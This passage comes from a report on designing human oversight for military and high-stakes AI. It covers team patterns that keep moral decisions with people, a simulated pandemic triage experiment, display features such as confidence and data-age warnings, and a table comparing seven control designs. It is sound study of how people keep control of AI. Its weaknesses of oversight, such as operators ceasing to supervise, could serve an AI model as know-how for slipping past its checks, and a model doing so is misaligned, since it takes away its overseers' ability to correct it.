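The human team and its AI would probably adapt at different times. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) proposes special laboratories in which the two would learn together, and notes that nearly all machine-learning systems stop learning before deployment. A system that kept learning in combat would be harder to certify, and it could pick up its operator's bad habits while the operator was learning to accept its mistakes.

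### Team patterns for moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make every decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, and machines to do the rest. A person can make these decisions during the mission or beforehand, and the researchers describe both arrangements as reusable "team design patterns".

The researchers' example is a surveillance drone that might fly low over civilians and invade their privacy. In one pattern, a person watches the drone and takes over if civilians appear. In another, a person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and it follows that rule. Like Santoro, who argues for early limits, the researchers usually prefer to settle as much as possible in advance, but they also want people to be able to make late changes.

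In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tested three team design patterns with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. In a simulated pandemic, the participants had to send each hospital patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds for everyone.

In the first arrangement, the software gave advice and the participant decided. In the second, the software handled routine patients and passed moral dilemmas to the participant, who could change the division of work. In the third, the software made every decision using rules based on the participant's earlier questionnaire answers, and the participant could only watch.

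Most participants preferred to receive advice and decide for themselves. They felt less responsible for the software's decisions when it shared the work, and least responsible when they could only watch. Answering the questionnaire did not make them feel in control, even when they thought the software was following their values. Feeling in control matters because people who do not feel responsible may stop supervising, but the feeling does not show that participants made better decisions.

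Sharing the work also meant that the software's routine decisions could limit the participant's moral ones. When the software sent a routine patient to intensive care, it used up a bed that the participant might need for a harder case. Five participants had trouble keeping track of the hospital. Drones could run short in the same way. If software sends every available drone to search one road, an officer may have none left to check whether a truck on another road is carrying civilians.

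The questionnaire shows how hard it is to settle values in advance. The software gave patients three points for severe symptoms, two for average ones and one for mild ones. It could add or subtract a quarter of a point for each of four traits, including age and whether the patient had children. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care if there was room. A patient with average symptoms and all four favoured traits would score three and qualify, while a severely ill patient with none of them would score two and go to an ordinary ward.

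Someone answering four questions might not foresee that result. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that software could show people the simulated consequences of their instructions. A commander could likewise test a drone's settings on past missions and check which vehicles it would have attacked.

Seven people are too few to rank the arrangements, and they all tried the three in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. In the closest military test, Van Diggelen and colleagues put only eight soldiers in a virtual-reality mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some wanted meaningful control but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight. These complaints can help designers, but the researchers had not yet chosen a team pattern for the mission, so the test does not show that any pattern is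 safe.

### Interface features that help any design

In any design, people need to know where the machine's information came from and how old it is. In the hospital experiment, one participant trusted the software's advice because "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. A note saying so might have made the participant more sceptical.

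A targeting display could show who identified a building, when someone last confirmed the identification and whether AI wrote any part of the report. For the Minab school, it could have shown the date of the old military label beside the date of the recent photograph. Designers would have to use warnings sparingly, because staff would soon learn to ignore a warning about old data if it appeared on 800 of 1,000 targets.

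A display should also show how confident the system is, but the figure needs testing. If software identifies 100 vehicles with 90% confidence each, about 90 of those identifications should be correct. Even a figure that passes this test can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that a model will still give an answer, possibly with high confidence, for a case unlike anything in its training data. The display should therefore warn the operator when a case is unfamiliar.

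Small chances of error also add up. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of inspection software that judges 95% of images correctly. If an item needs 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 79%. A drone operator who sees "95%" beside each of 30 vehicles might think the whole list is probably right, when it probably contains an error. The display could also show the chance of at least one error in the list.

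Explanations need to be quick to read. The health professionals said they valued the software's explanations but seldom used them during the task because they were short of time. Several wanted pictures instead of text. The professionals most often asked for an explanation when the software disagreed with them. This habit doesn't help when the person and the software make the same mistake, so a display should show the most important piece of contrary evidence even when the two agree.

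Finally, designers can slow down irreversible steps. Software could let an officer move a drone with one click but require a second person, or a ten-second pause, before an attack on a building. In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have given the Patriot system time to correct its mistake. But people may learn to sit through a pause without checking anything. An army should use a pause only when the attack can wait, and should plant errors in tests to see whether reviewers catch more of them with the pause.

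### How the designs compare

Only two of the seven designs, the automatic safety stop and defensive weapons within narrow limits, have records from regular service. Auto GCAS has the clearer record, while that of defensive weapons includes serious friendly-fire accidents. The X-62A has flown real tests but not combat missions. The handler and separate-operator designs are proposals, the co-learning team is a computer simulation, and researchers have tried the moral patterns only in small experiments.

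An army can combine designs. An armed drone could have narrow operating limits, a handler who knows its faults and an automatic stop that prevents attacks on protected sites. The army would still have to test the combination, because a handler who relies on the automatic stop may check less carefully.

| Design | Suitable task | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine as a last safety stop | Preventing a clear, measurable error, such as flying into the ground | Service record: 12 or 13 pilots saved, by the developers' counts | Misses dangers that its data leave out |
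| AI with a safety pilot aboard | Testing software that flies an aircraft | Test flights, including mock dogfights | Protection ends when the pilot leaves |
| Defensive weapon within narrow limits | Stopping fast missiles in an area clear of friendly traffic | Decades of service, with some friendly-fire accidents | Conditions change after the crew switches it on |
| One handler for each system | Using a small number of complex systems | Proposal | An update makes the handler's experience misleading |
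| Separate AI operators | Supervising many weapons that an enemy is trying to fool | Proposal | Models share errors, or each person assumes the other has checked |
| People and AI that adapt to each other | Training and planning between missions | Computer simulation without human participants | Each learns the other's mistakes |
| Patterns for moral decisions | Slower missions in which people can separate moral choices from routine ones | Small experiments with seven health professionals and eight soldiers | Routine decisions by the machine limit the person's choices |
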